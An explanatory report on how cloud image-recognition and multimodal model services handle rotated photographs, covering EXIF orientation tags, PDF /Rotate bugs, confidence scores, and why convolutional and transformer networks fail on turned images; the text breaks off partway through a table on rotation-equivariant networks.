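# Image-recognition services as black boxes: rotated photographs, other systematic failures, and what they mean for deployment

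## What is an image-recognition service, and what can its customer see?

An image-recognition service is a computer model that a company runs on its own machines and sells access to over the internet. A customer sends a picture and gets back, for example, a list of the things in it, boxes around them, the text on a sign, or a description in sentences. The customer needs no training data or special hardware. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI all sell such services, and businesses use them for routine work. In *Top Image Recognition Tools Compared in 2026*, the industry analyst Dilmegani reports that the property company CoStar Group passes about 150,000 image and video uploads a day through Amazon's service to catch unwanted material, and that a French insurance group uses Google's to read driving licences and registration papers.

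Such a service is a black box to its customers, meaning that they can observe its inputs and outputs but not its workings. They cannot see the model's internal numbers or the photographs used to train it, and the provider may replace the model without telling them. This matters more because the services fail repeatedly on certain kinds of picture that people find easy, rather than at random. Photographs turned on their side are the clearest case. OpenAI warns customers that its models may misinterpret rotated or upside-down images.

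### The path of one photograph

Suppose a customer uses a phone to photograph a lighthouse on a rocky shore and sends the file to a service. The table shows what happens to the file in Amazon Rekognition, which returns labels, and in one of OpenAI's models, which returns text.

| Step | What happens | Customer of Rekognition | Customer of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | The file goes to the provider | Chooses the file | Chooses the file and writes a question |
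| Decoding | Software unpacks the file into pixels | Cannot see the result | Cannot see the result |
| Resizing | Software shrinks a large picture | Has no setting for it | Picks a level of detail |
| Model | The model computes an answer | Sees a version number | Picks a model by name |
| Threshold | Software drops labels with low scores | Sets the cut-off | Has no equivalent |
| Answer | The result comes back | Sees labels, scores and some boxes | Sees text |

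Providers limit what a customer can upload. Rekognition takes only JPEG and PNG files, according to AWS's *DetectLabels*, the reference page for its labelling function (AWS is Amazon's cloud-computing arm). Microsoft's older service takes files of under 4 megabytes, and each side of the picture must measure more than 50 and less than 16,000 pixels, according to the Chinese edition of Microsoft's *What is Image Analysis?*

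A JPEG file holds a compressed picture. Decoding turns it into a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue light, and the model takes those numbers as input. Whether the grid comes out upright depends partly on the orientation tag, a field in the file that specifies how to rotate the pixels for display.

Resizing determines how much detail reaches the model, and OpenAI publishes its rules for it. Its recent models cover the picture with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and a setting called "detail" limits how large the picture may be. A 12-megapixel phone photograph of 4,032 by 3,024 pixels needs 126 × 95 = 11,970 patches at full size. GPT-6 Astra, one of the current models, accepts all of them on the setting "original". On "high" the limit is 2,500 patches, so the software shrinks the photograph to about 1,830 pixels across. On "low" the picture has to fit into 512 by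 512 pixels, which leaves 16 × 12 = 192 patches. A road sign 60 pixels wide in the original photograph is then about 8 pixels wide, too small to read. If the customer doesn't specify a setting, GPT-6 Astra uses the equivalent of "original" and the older GPT-5.4 uses the equivalent of "high", so switching models can also change the picture that the model receives.

The customer cannot see the model itself. A version number or model name identifies which model gave the answer, which helps with record-keeping but not with predicting what that model will do with an unusual picture. In *Requirements of API Documentation*, Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2020) complained that providers such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft did not adequately tell developers how their computer vision services behave in operation or change over time. OpenAI's resizing rules now give customers of the newer services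 some idea of what happens to a picture before it reaches the model, but not of what happens inside the model.

### Labelling services and multimodal models

The older kind of service, the labelling service, picks its answers from a fixed list. It cannot name a thing that is missing from the list, even if the picture shows it clearly. Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition and Microsoft's Azure Image Analysis all work mainly this way. Google's list had more than 10,000 entries by June 2017, according to Google Cloud's *Vision release notes*. The provider decides what is on the list. In February 2020, for example, Google replaced gendered labels such as "man" and "woman" with "person", on the ground that nobody can infer a person's gender from appearance.

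A multimodal model is a language model that also accepts images. It converts patches of the image into tokens, the same units it uses for words. It then processes them together with the customer's question and generates a reply. It has no fixed list of answers, and the customer can ask about anything.

In AWS's sample answer from Rekognition, a picture with a lighthouse, a rock and the sea gets the scores lighthouse 98.5, rock 79.2 and sea 75.1 (rounded). A multimodal model, asked what the picture shows, might reply, to take an invented example, that a white lighthouse stands on a rocky headland with a calm sea behind it. The customer could then ask whether the lamp is lit or whether the tide is out. The sentence comes without scores, and if the customer asks for some, the model generates them in the same way as the rest of its text. The wording may also differ from one request to the next,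 which makes the answer harder for another program to act on.

Multimodal models now do much of what customers used to buy labelling services for, but Google and Amazon still sell those services in late 2026. In July 2026, Google Cloud's *Vision API 淘汰項目*, the Chinese edition of its list of withdrawn features, had only two entries, which were celebrity recognition and a version of the text reader for customers' own machines. Amazon's Rekognition does not appear in AWS's *Services in Sunset*, a list of products due to close that has entries up to 29 September 2026. Amazon closed Rekognition's streaming video and bulk image analysis to new customers on 30 April 2026, but AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes* says that the other features continue as before.

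Microsoft will support existing customers of Azure Image Analysis until 25 September 2028, when it will retire the service and requests to it will fail. It directs customers who only need to analyse text or faces to specialised products, and most of the rest to GPT models or to Content Understanding, a managed service that also uses generative AI. Support for Custom Vision, the Azure tool that lets customers train models with their own labels, ends on the same date, according to Microsoft's *What is Custom Vision?* A customer who moves from Image Analysis to a GPT model will have to rewrite every rule of the form "accept the label if it scores above 80".

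### Labels, boxes, scores and thresholds

A label names a thing, a scene or an idea. Each label comes with a confidence score, which runs from 0 to 100 at Amazon and from 0 to 1 at Google. A label may describe the whole photograph rather than an object in it. For example, Google Cloud gives a sample response that begins with "Street" at 0.873 and "Snapshot" at 0.852.

A bounding box is a rectangle around one object. Rekognition gives the box's left edge, top edge, width and height as fractions of the picture. If the lighthouse's box has the values 0.40, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.60 in a picture 1,000 pixels wide and 800 high, it starts 400 pixels from the left and 80 from the top, and measures 150 by 480 pixels. Rekognition returns boxes only for common objects, and each box has its own confidence score. Google Cloud returns ordinary labels without boxes and uses a different feature to return objects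 with them, according to *AnnotateImageResponse*, the reference page for its answers.

A threshold is the score below which the service, or the customer's own program, discards labels. Rekognition's default is 55, which keeps all three labels for the lighthouse picture. A threshold of 76 removes the sea label, and 80 leaves only the lighthouse. A missing label can therefore mean that the model did not recognise something in the photograph or that the threshold removed its label, and the customer can only find out which by repeating the request with a lower threshold.

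Raising the threshold lets fewer false labels through but also loses more true ones. Dilmegani ran 100 pictures through the three labelling services at their default settings, looking for people, helmets, gloves, hats and masks. At least 89% of each service's detections were right, but the services missed many of the objects. Dilmegani attributes this to defaults that favour few false alarms, though he tried no other settings. No service found any masks, because none had a label for masks in its default list. The evidence is thin because the test was small and nobody can repeat it, since Dilmegani keeps the pictures secret to stop providers training on them.

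### Why 0.9 need not mean nine in ten

AWS's *minConfidence*, a page on the video version of Rekognition, defines confidence as "how certain Amazon Rekognition is" that a label is correct. The model computes this score from the pixels, and nobody checks it against the truth before it reaches the customer. A score of 0.9 would mean a 90% chance of being right if the service were calibrated, so that nine in ten of all the labels it returned with that score were correct. Amazon's definition does not include calibration.

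One of AWS's own examples is hard to reconcile with treating confidence scores as probabilities. For a picture of a tulip, AWS shows three labels, "flower", "plant" and "tulip", each with a confidence of 99.0562. If these were probabilities, "plant" should normally score higher than "tulip", because the object could be some other plant. Equal scores would mean there was no chance of that. It seems more likely that the service copies the score for "tulip" to the broader labels.

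Scores also shift when the provider changes the model. In October 2021 Google Cloud told customers that a new text-reading model would change the distribution of its confidence scores. A cut-off of 0.9 may therefore let through a different share of answers after the change. The shift does not by itself prove bad calibration, since a better model could rightly give higher scores. For some judgements, such as whether a picture is violent, Google returns only verbal bands from "very unlikely" to "very likely", which it says are meant to keep results stable across model upgrades.

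Even a score that is well calibrated on the provider's test pictures may not be well calibrated on the customer's. For example, a shop that sends clean product photographs might find that 97 in 100 labels with a score of 0.9 are correct, while a housing agency that sends tenants' phone snapshots might find that 70 are. (These numbers are made up.) Each customer can learn how often its 0.9 labels are correct only by checking a sample of its own pictures by hand.

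### Systematic and random error

An error is systematic when it recurs on a describable kind of picture, such as photographs turned on their side. Random errors follow no such pattern. A service's overall accuracy does not distinguish between the two.

Given 900 upright photographs and 100 sideways ones, two services could each get 950 right. Service A's 50 errors might be spread evenly across all the photographs, while Service B's 50 might all be on the sideways ones.

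| | Errors on 900 upright photographs | Errors on 100 sideways photographs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service A | 45 (5%) | 5 (5%) | 95% |
| Service B | 0 (0%) | 50 (50%) | 95% |

Service B fails on half of the sideways photographs, but this can't be seen from its overall accuracy of 95%. A small spot check wouldn't reveal it either, because in a random sample of 20 photographs, either service would make one error on average, and only about two of the photographs would be sideways. Counting the errors on sideways photographs separately reveals the difference between the services. If the 50 errors were distributed by chance, the number among the 100 sideways photographs would nearly always be between 1 and 9, so chance can't explain why all 50 are there.

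Service B's accuracy also depends on the customer's photographs. If *s* is the share that are sideways, B's accuracy is 1 − *s*/2. A customer with no sideways photographs would get 100% accuracy. One whose photographs are 40% sideways, perhaps because staff scan old prints without turning them upright, would get 80%. Service A would give both customers 95%. A published accuracy figure therefore applies to a new customer only if the customer's mix of pictures resembles the one in the test, or if the errors are random.

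Random errors are also easier to correct. If Service A misreads one photograph of a parcel, it will probably read a second one correctly. A second photograph helps much less with Service B if the courier holds the phone the same way again.

### Turned pictures and turned objects

"Sideways" can mean two things. In-plane rotation turns the flat picture, like a print turned on a table. In an unusual pose, the object itself was already turned when it was photographed, as when a bus lies on its side after a crash.

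In-plane rotation angles in this report are counter-clockwise, so 90° is a quarter turn to the left, 180° turns the picture upside down, and 270° is a quarter turn to the right. A quarter turn moves pixels without recolouring or losing any, so turning the picture back restores it exactly. If the picture is *W* pixels wide, and *x* and *y* count from zero at the top left corner, a turn of 90° moves the pixel at (*x*, *y*) to (*y*, *W* − 1 − *x*). At angles in between, such as 30°, software has to blend neighbouring pixels and either fill or crop the corners, which alters the picture slightly.

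No such operation undoes an unusual pose. The photograph of the overturned bus may show its roof or underside, which a photograph of a bus in traffic would not show, and the road beneath it is still level. Rotating the picture by 90° may make the bus upright, but the road then runs up the side of the frame.

The three angles that Google Cloud returns for a face reflect the same distinction. Roll is how far the face leans to the left or right within the picture. If the face looks straight into the camera, rotating the photograph changes only the roll. Pan is how far the face points to one side, and tilt is how far it points up or down. Changing either one changes which parts of the head are visible, which rotating the photograph cannot do.

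## How does a photograph arrive sideways?

Many sideways photographs come from phones, which often store a picture on its side with an instruction to turn it. If a program between the phone and the model doesn't follow the instruction, the model receives the picture sideways. Scans, screenshots and some other pictures have no instruction and may be sideways from the start.

### The orientation tag

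A camera's sensor reads out its pixels row by row, in the same order however the photographer holds the camera. Phones usually store the pixels in that order too, so the first pixel in the file comes from the same corner of the sensor, even if that corner was at the bottom when the person took the photograph.

To make up for this, the phone uses a motion sensor to detect the direction of gravity and writes a number from 1 to 8, called the orientation tag, into the file. The tag is part of the Exif metadata that a camera adds to a photo file, which also includes the shutter speed, the date and often the location. A photo viewer reads the tag and turns the picture before displaying it.

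| Tag | Where the first stored row belongs | What a viewer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top | Nothing |
| 3 | Bottom | Half turn |
| 6 | Right side | Quarter turn clockwise |
| 8 | Left side | Quarter turn counter-clockwise |
| 2, 4, 5, 7 | Top, bottom, left side, right side | Flips the picture, and for 5 and 7 also gives it a quarter turn |

The values in the last row are for mirror images and rarely occur.

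Cameras could have avoided the problem by rotating the pixels before saving them. *The most evil feature ever conceived*, a blog post about the orientation tag, attributes their failure to do so to the image-processing chips, which could not produce rotated JPEG files directly. Camera makers wrote a flag into the file instead, using a field that already existed in TIFF, an older image format.

### A photograph with tag 6

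Suppose someone holds a phone upright to photograph the lighthouse. The phone stores a picture 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high and gives it tag 6. In the stored picture, the lighthouse is rotated 90° and lies on its side with its lamp towards the left edge.

A viewer rotates the picture 90 degrees clockwise, making it 3,000 pixels wide and 4,000 high. With coordinates still counted from the top left corner, the pixel at (*x*, *y*) moves to (2999 − *y*, *x*). A lamp at (200, 1500) in the stored picture moves to (1499, 200), halfway across and near the top.

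A program that skips the tag passes on the stored grid, with the lamp still at the left. The customer who opens the same file on a phone or in a browser sees an upright lighthouse, because those programs apply the tag. Looking at the photograph therefore doesn't explain why the service got it wrong. The dimensions are a better clue. If the customer's program reports a width of 4,000 and a height of 3,000 for a photograph that looks taller than it is wide, the program is skipping the tag. (This doesn't work for tag 3, since a half turn leaves the dimensions the same.)

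### How software loses the tag

Many programs ignore the tag. In October 2019 the programmer Adam Geitgey pointed out in *The Dumb Reason Your Fancy Computer Vision App Isn't Working* that almost any Python library, including the machine-learning libraries TensorFlow and Keras, loads the pixels as stored. Most people write image-recognition software in Python, so a developer who follows the usual steps gets sideways pictures without any error message.

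Browsers can do the same thing. In the bug report *createImageBitmap() from Blob loses exif orientation*, Swan (2022) described a fault in WebKit, the software on which Apple's Safari browser runs. Swan's test photograph appeared upright when a web page displayed it in the ordinary way, but sideways when code on the page decoded and drew it. A website that shrinks photographs in the browser before uploading them could therefore send sideways copies of pictures that its visitors saw upright.

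Other programs delete the orientation tag, so nothing in the file records that the picture needs turning. The tag is often removed with the rest of the Exif metadata for privacy, since the metadata can include where someone took the photograph. Many sharing platforms remove the metadata on upload, according to *EXIF and image metadata*, an appendix to a textbook on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology website. The picture still appears upright if the software turns the pixels before deleting the tag.

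Google's Open Images (2018) is a collection of about 9 million training photographs from Flickr. The people who prepared the copies removed all the metadata, including the orientation tag, but did not rotate the pixels to compensate. Annotators then drew bounding boxes on the sideways pictures. This affected 2.6% of the collection, more than 200,000 photographs. When Google's viewer loaded the originals from Flickr, the boxes appeared in the wrong places.

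To repair this, Google compared each photograph with the smaller copy on Flickr, which had the orientation the user had chosen. A program tried the possible rotations and kept the one whose pixels matched. This was possible only for the 85.5% of photographs that were still on Flickr. Google then published the angles and left people using the collection to rotate the pictures themselves.

Some companies remove the tag deliberately. Labelbox, which makes software for drawing boxes on training pictures, removes it so that the boxes always match the stored pixels, but the picture stays sideways.

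### Geese in Google's demonstration

Geitgey uploaded a photograph of geese with an orientation tag to the demonstration page for Google's Cloud Vision service, and found that it ignored the tag and processed the picture sideways. The service still detected some of the birds, but labelled them only "Animal". When Geitgey uploaded the picture upright, it labelled them "Goose".

A test that accepts any true label would not count "animal" as an error, but a customer's program that searches for geese would still miss the photograph. Geitgey's demonstration used a single picture, which is enough to show that the demonstration page ignored the tag, but not how often a sideways picture gets a vaguer label.

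Google does not appear to document whether Cloud Vision applies the tag today. An undated thread on its customer forum, *Text Detection of Google Vision API send back rotated boundingPolies*, suggests that the trouble continued after 2019. A customer, onudon, reported that the boxes around text came back rotated for photographs from a Pixel 7, which Google released in 2022. The demonstration page had the same fault. The reply recommended removing the tag before uploading. This makes the boxes fit, because viewers then also display the picture as stored, but it does not turn the picture upright, so it would not have helped with the geese.

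Providers of multimodal models publish little more. Google's Gemini guide, *Image understanding*, advises customers to verify that their images are correctly rotated. Anthropic's Claude guide, *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, mentions "orientation correction" as a routine step on its servers, but does not specify whether the correction uses the tag or the content of the picture. A customer who needs to know can upload the same photograph twice, once with the tag and once with the pixels already turned, and compare the answers.

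### Boxes from Amazon Rekognition

AWS's *Getting image orientation and bounding box coordinates* says that if a photograph has an orientation tag, Amazon Rekognition returns boxes that fit the upright picture, so the customer can draw them without conversion. The page does not explain whether Rekognition turns the picture before running the model or only converts the boxes afterwards, and this affects whether the labels are right.

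Until August 2021, Rekognition estimated the orientation of photographs without a tag and returned it in a field called OrientationCorrection. The field still exists but is always null, so the customer has to work out which way up the photograph is and then rotate both the picture and the boxes.

Take an untagged photograph that is 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high as stored, and that needs a quarter turn clockwise. Rekognition returns a box with left 0.20, top 0.30, width 0.10 and height 0.15. The conversion goes as follows:

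1. In the stored picture, the box starts 0.20 × 4,000 = 800 pixels from the left and 0.30 × 3,000 = 900 pixels from the top. It is 400 pixels wide and 450 high, so its lower edge is 1,350 pixels from the top.
2. The turn makes the bottom of the stored picture the left side of the upright one. The box's lower edge was 3,000 − 1,350 = 1,650 pixels from the bottom, so its new left edge is at 1,650.
3. The left side of the stored picture becomes the top, so the new top edge is at 800.
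4. Width and height change places. The box is now 450 pixels wide and 400 high.

For a stored picture of width *W* and height *H*, the new left edge is *H* × (1 − top − height) and the new top edge is *W* × left.

AWS still publishes Java sample code with these two formulas, but the code stops before reaching them if OrientationCorrection is null, which it now always is. With that check removed, the code still prints the old width and height without swapping them. In the example, this misplaces two edges by 50 pixels, and the error would be much larger for a long, thin object such as a lighthouse. The Python version prints zero for the left and top edges of every box.

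Rekognition's boxes for a tagged photograph already refer to the upright picture, so converting them is also a mistake. If the photograph above had tag 6 and Rekognition found the same object, it would return a box with left 0.55, top 0.20, width 0.15 and height 0.10. These are fractions of the upright picture, which is 3,000 pixels wide, so the left edge is again at 1,650. A program whose image library ignores the tag would multiply 0.55 by 4,000 instead and put the edge at 2,200.

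Different conventions for angles make such mistakes more likely. The clockwise quarter turn in this example is tag 6 in Exif and "ROTATE_90" in AWS's code. In Open Images, where angles run counter-clockwise, it is 270.

### Scanned pages and OpenAI's PDF conversion

PDF files have their own version of the orientation tag, an entry called /Rotate. A scanner can store the image of a page sideways and set /Rotate so that PDF viewers display the page upright. When a customer sends a PDF to a multimodal model, the provider's software first converts the pages to images and has to apply /Rotate while doing so.

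On 10 April 2026 a user reported to OpenAI that its software ignored the /Rotate entry. The user then described the fault on OpenAI's developer forum in *ChatGPT bug with scanned pdfs that use /Rotate flag (all gpt version)* (sirk390, 2026). The post includes a short program that reproduces the problem by drawing a random six-digit number near the top of a blank page, 1,240 pixels wide and 1,754 high, and saving the page as two PDF files. The first file stores the page upright. The second stores it turned a quarter clockwise, with a /Rotate value that turns it back, so both look the same in a PDF viewer.

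According to sirk390, the fault occurred every time with GPT-4.1, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, both on the website with "thinking" switched off and through the API. The models either could not read the content or made it up. Google's Gemini read such files correctly.

The post also suggests, as an explanation, that OpenAI's software passed on only a square cut from one side of the sideways page. This would be worse than an ordinary rotation, because part of the page would never reach the model. The sideways page in the test is 1,754 pixels wide, so a 1,240-pixel square leaves out a strip 514 pixels wide. The number is near the right-hand end, so if the square starts at the left, the number is in the missing strip and no model could read it.

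Someone signing as "Mark G." confirmed that other users had raised the problem, said engineers were looking into it but had no fix yet, and suggested saving the PDF again with the rotation applied to the page itself. The thread contains no later news of a fix and does not cover the GPT-6 models. It is a forum report with no published counts of failed runs, and the explanation about the square is the user's own. But anyone can run the program, so a customer who relies on scanned PDFs can quickly check whether the fault still affects their model.

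### Pictures without a usable tag

Someone who lays a page sideways on a scanner gets a sideways image, and the scanner may have no way to detect it. Motiramani and Chowdhury (2026) report in *Fixing rotated PDFs before they become bad text to speech audio* that about 5% of the PDFs received by Paper2Audio, a service that turns documents into speech, are scans. About 5% of those scans have pages that are 90°, 180° or 270° from upright, so roughly one PDF in 400 is a scan with rotated pages. These figures come from one company's customers, and an archive or insurer that receives mostly scans could expect a much higher share.

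Motiramani and Chowdhury found that if one page of a scan was sideways, usually all of them were. The documents the company corrected averaged about 25 pages. They say the text-reading models tend to invent text on such pages, which is harder to catch than a visible failure. Their service now checks for rotation before it reads a document.

A screenshot copies the pixels on the screen, so if an app displays a photograph sideways, the screenshot stores it sideways with no tag to correct it. If an installer mounts a fixed camera on its side, all the pictures from that camera will be sideways, even if sideways pictures are a tiny share of the customer's total.

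Phones can also write the wrong tag. When someone holds a phone flat above a document on a desk, gravity pulls straight through the screen, so the motion sensor can't determine which edge of the page is the top. Even a correct tag only records how the person held the phone. If the phone is upright but a cereal box in front of it is on its side, the writing on the box will still be sideways in the photograph.

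### Photographs taken by blind people

Blind people photograph things to find out what they are, but they cannot check the photographs by looking at them. They used the phone app VizWiz to send such photographs, often with a question, to sighted people who answered remotely. *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (Chiu, Zhao and Gurari, 2020) used 39,181 of these photographs to measure how often each kind of fault occurs.

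Five paid workers looked at each picture. Each worker either described it in a sentence or marked it as unrecognisable, then ticked any faults from a list, which included needing to be rotated to be viewed properly. A fault counted if at least two of the five ticked it.

| | Share of all pictures |
|---|---|
| Parts of the subject outside the frame | 55.6% |
| Blur | 41.0% |
| Needs turning | 17.5% |
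| Unrecognisable | 14.8% |

About one picture in six needed rotating, but the two-worker rule is lenient. At least two workers ticked "no issues" for 48.4% of the pictures, and at least two reported bad framing for 55.6%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some pictures counted as both badly framed and free of faults. A stricter rule would probably have given a lower figure for rotation too.

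Rotation caused people little trouble. Only 8.3% of the pictures that needed turning were unrecognisable, compared with 14.8% of all pictures and just over 40% of those with bad lighting or something in the way. The workers could turn the picture on their screens, and Chiu and colleagues add that a viewer can also tilt their head. The collection includes about 6,300 real photographs that needed turning but that people could still recognise.

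*It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) later used VizWiz photographs to test how well multimodal models identify household products. The test had 729 pictures without faults and 1,130 with faults such as blur, bad framing or rotation. People had been able to describe all of them. The best model, GPT-4.1, identified the product in 98% of the clean pictures, 75% of the faulty ones, and 69% of those with more than one fault. The results don't show how much of the drop comes from rotation, because they combine it with the other faults. OpenAI has also replaced GPT-4.1 several times since.

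The same researchers surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people who use such tools, most of them at least weekly to identify products. Respondents rated how much each of six faults harms the descriptions they get, on a scale from 1 to 4. Rotation had the lowest average, at 3.13, and framing had the highest, at 3.54. But 15 people were not sure about rotation, more than for any other fault. They may have had no way to tell, since a wrong description does not show what caused the error. One respondent complained that reporting a bad photograph is not enough, because "you have to tell someone how to fix it".

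## Why does a sideways photograph confuse a model but not a person?

A photograph turned on its side contains the same pixels, and people can usually still tell what it shows. Many image-recognition models do much worse, because nothing in their design connects a turned picture with the upright one and nearly every photograph they learn from is upright.

### Invariance and equivariance

Let *x* be a picture, *R* a rotation and *f* a model, so that *Rx* is the rotated picture and *f*(*x*) is the model's answer to the original. The model is invariant to the rotation if

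*f*(*Rx*) = *f*(*x*)

so that turning the picture leaves the answer unchanged. Customers usually want this from labels, since a lighthouse is still a lighthouse in a sideways photograph.

A bounding box has to move with the picture. If the lamp is near the top of the upright photograph, a turn of 90° takes it to the left edge, and its box should go there too. The model is equivariant if

*f*(*Rx*) = *R f*(*x*)

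so that turning the picture turns the answer by the same amount.

Invariance to rotation can do harm when orientation matters. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a model that gave both the same label would misread meters. A warehouse that checks whether parcels are upright also needs an answer that changes when the picture turns. An equivariant model keeps the information about direction that an invariant one discards.

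### Filters and turned edges

Convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition in the 2010s, consist largely of filters, which are small grids of numbers. The network lays a filter over a patch of the picture, multiplies each number by the brightness of the pixel beneath it, and adds up the results. A high total means the patch matches the filter's pattern.

Suppose a filter has three identical rows, (−1, 0, 1), and a patch that brightens from left to right has three identical rows, (0, 0.5, 1). Each row gives (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0.5) + (1 × 1) = 1, so the total is 3. The patch is then turned by 90°, which brings its bright side to the top.

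| | Original patch | Filter's result | Turned patch | Filter's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Middle row | 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom row | 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 3 | | 0 |

The filter gives the turned edge the same total as a blank wall.

Shifting the patch moves the filter's response without changing its value, because the network applies the same filter at every position. If the edge moves 50 pixels to the right, the response of 3 also moves 50 pixels to the right. This makes convolution equivariant to shifts. If the network then adds up the responses over the whole picture, the sum is invariant, meaning it is the same wherever the edge was.

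A trained network also has filters for horizontal edges, so it doesn't miss the turned edge altogether. The bigger difficulty comes in later layers, where filters respond to arrangements of earlier responses. One might respond to a lamp room above a tower with vertical sides. In the sideways photograph, the sides are horizontal and the lamp room is to the left of the tower. Unless training has produced a filter for that arrangement too, no filter responds strongly to it.

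Even the tolerance for shifts is only approximate, because most networks save computing time by keeping the responses at only some positions. Suppose a network keeps only the even-numbered positions in each row. It keeps a response at position 4, but if the picture shifts by one pixel and the response moves to position 3, the network discards it.

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested six networks on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures used to train and test networks. They moved or resized each photograph by a single pixel, a change too small for people to notice. In some set-ups, this changed the network's top answer almost 30% of the time. The effect was largest when they had shrunk the photograph and placed it in a bigger frame. With ordinary crops, the top answer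 changed about 5% to 14% of the time.

Blurring the responses before discarding some of them only reduces the problem. With blurring, a one-pixel shift still changed the network's answer for about 15% of the shrunken photographs. These networks date from the mid-2010s, and Azulay and Weiss did not test rotation. But convolution is designed to handle shifts, and it has no similar mechanism for rotation.

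### Patches and their positions

Many newer models, including multimodal ones, use a transformer instead. A vision transformer converts patches of the picture into tokens, then adds a marker to each token for the patch's position. Without the markers, shuffling the patches would not change the result, because the transformer compares all the tokens with one another regardless of their order.

A rotation changes both the position and the content of a patch. Suppose the picture is 224 pixels square and is divided into 14 rows of 14 patches, each 16 pixels square. The lamp is in the eighth patch of the top row, which is patch 7 when counting along the rows from zero. A 90° turn moves it to the seventh patch down the left-hand column, which is patch 84, so its token now has a different position marker.

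The pixels inside the patch also change places. The model reads them row by row as a list of 256. The pixel in the top left corner was first in the list, but the rotation moves it to the bottom left corner, where it is 241st. Each position in the list has its own learned weight, so the model now multiplies nearly every pixel by a different weight and produces a different token.

A transformer can learn that both tokens belong to a lighthouse, but only if its training pictures include turned lighthouses or something else that teaches it the same thing. Switching from convolutional networks to transformers therefore does not solve the problem. Tuggener, Stadelmann and Schmidhuber (2023) report in *Efficient Rotation Invariance in Deep Neural Networks through Artificial Mental Rotation* that both kinds of network perform very poorly on rotated pictures.

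### Upright photographs in training

People usually take photographs with the camera upright and the subject near the middle. Azulay and Weiss call this photographer's bias. In ImageNet, for example, almost every picture of a Tibetan terrier is a centred close-up of the dog's face. A network can learn to recognise these pictures without learning what the dog looks like from a distance.

Azulay and Weiss also tested whether the bias affects how well a network tolerates small shifts. They ranked photographs by their similarity to the nearest training pictures. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for the most similar photographs, but it did nearly 30% of the time for the least similar. If networks learn to tolerate even tiny shifts only in pictures that resemble their training data, what they learn from upright photographs may carry over poorly to sideways ones.

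Some sideways photographs get into training collections by accident, as happened with Open Images. Developers can add many more through augmentation, which means training the model on altered copies of the collection's pictures, such as crops, mirror images or rotations.

Developers often leave large rotations out of augmentation because rotating an image that far can make its label wrong. A half turn changes a 6 into a 9 and a sign pointing left into a sign pointing right, while small tilts are safer. A developer who trains one model for thousands of labels can't easily check which labels stay correct after a half turn.

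Training on rotated pictures would also have done little to raise scores on the standard tests developers used to compare their models. *Compensating for Large In-Plane Rotations in Natural Images* (2016) argued that adding such pictures to the training set would be "largely fruitless", because the test pictures were upright too. The extra training would still help customers whose pictures arrive sideways.

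The same bias probably affects current multimodal models. *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) suggests that these models identify upright pictures so reliably because most of their training pictures were upright.

### Training on rotated pictures

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested how small rotations affect a network and how much augmentation helps. They used ResNet-50, a common convolutional network of the time, and rotated ImageNet photographs by up to 30° either way. In one test they chose the angle at random. In a harder test they tried 31 angles, two degrees apart, and counted a photograph as correct only if the network classified it correctly at all 31.

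| Training | Unaltered photographs | Random angle | All 31 angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 67.9% | 45.0% |
| With random rotations and shifts | 66.0% | 69.3% | 47.3% |
| On the hardest of ten random changes | 76.1% | 73.7% | 61.1% |

With standard training, a random tilt lowered the network's accuracy by 8 percentage points, and the network classified fewer than half of the photographs correctly at all 31 angles. The errors fell in separate ranges of angles, so the network could classify a photograph correctly at one angle, get it wrong at a slightly larger one, and get it right again at a larger one still.

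Turning a photograph inside a fixed frame also cuts off its corners, which might have explained the errors. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test with black borders wide enough to keep the whole picture, using a network trained on bordered pictures. The network still classified only 23.8% of the pictures correctly at every angle, so missing corners were not the main cause.

On ImageNet, ordinary augmentation raised accuracy on tilted photographs by one to three percentage points but lowered it on unaltered ones by ten. It worked much better on handwritten digits, where the share classified correctly at every angle rose from 71% to 98% with no loss of accuracy on upright digits. Digits are far simpler images than photographs, and a 30° tilt is too small to turn a 6 into a 9.

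The last row of the table shows a method that needs more computation. For each training picture, the program makes ten randomly altered copies, finds the one on which the network does worst, and trains on that. This improved the results on tilted photographs without reducing accuracy on upright ones, but training took about six times as long. For a company that trains a large model, that is a lot of extra computing for an improvement that standard tests don't measure.

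These figures do not apply directly to sideways photographs, because Engstrom and colleagues did not test 90° turns. A 90° turn is a bigger change than a tilt, but unlike a tilt, it does not blend pixels or leave empty corners. Training a network on tilted photographs may not help it with sideways ones, because in Azulay and Weiss's experiments with small photographs, augmentation helped mainly with the kinds of change included in the network's training.

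Training on larger rotations can work. Abbas and Deny tested 38 networks on synthetic objects in *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in those tests, networks trained on rotated pictures did well on in-plane rotations but still failed on objects rotated in three dimensions. It also reports that the networks did worst when an object was 90° from its usual position. If this holds for ordinary photographs, the quarter turn that phones and scanners most often introduce is also the hardest for a model not trained on it.

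Extra training has given mixed results with multimodal models. Niu and colleagues trained one to identify which way up a picture was. It became much better at recognising upside-down pictures, but not at telling a quarter turn to the left from one to the right. As training went on, each gain in recognising one of the quarter turns came with a loss on the other. Identifying a picture's orientation is a different task from naming what is in it, so such training might still improve labels.

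### Networks with rotation built in

Another remedy is to make the network equivariant by design. Cohen and Welling published a network of this kind in 2016. Its layers apply every filter in several orientations. With four copies of the filter from the example above, each a quarter turn from the last, the totals are:

| Filter | Original patch | Patch turned 90° |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 3 | 0 |
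| Turned 90° | 0 | 3 |
| Turned 180° | −3 | 0 |
| Turned 270° | 0 | −3 |

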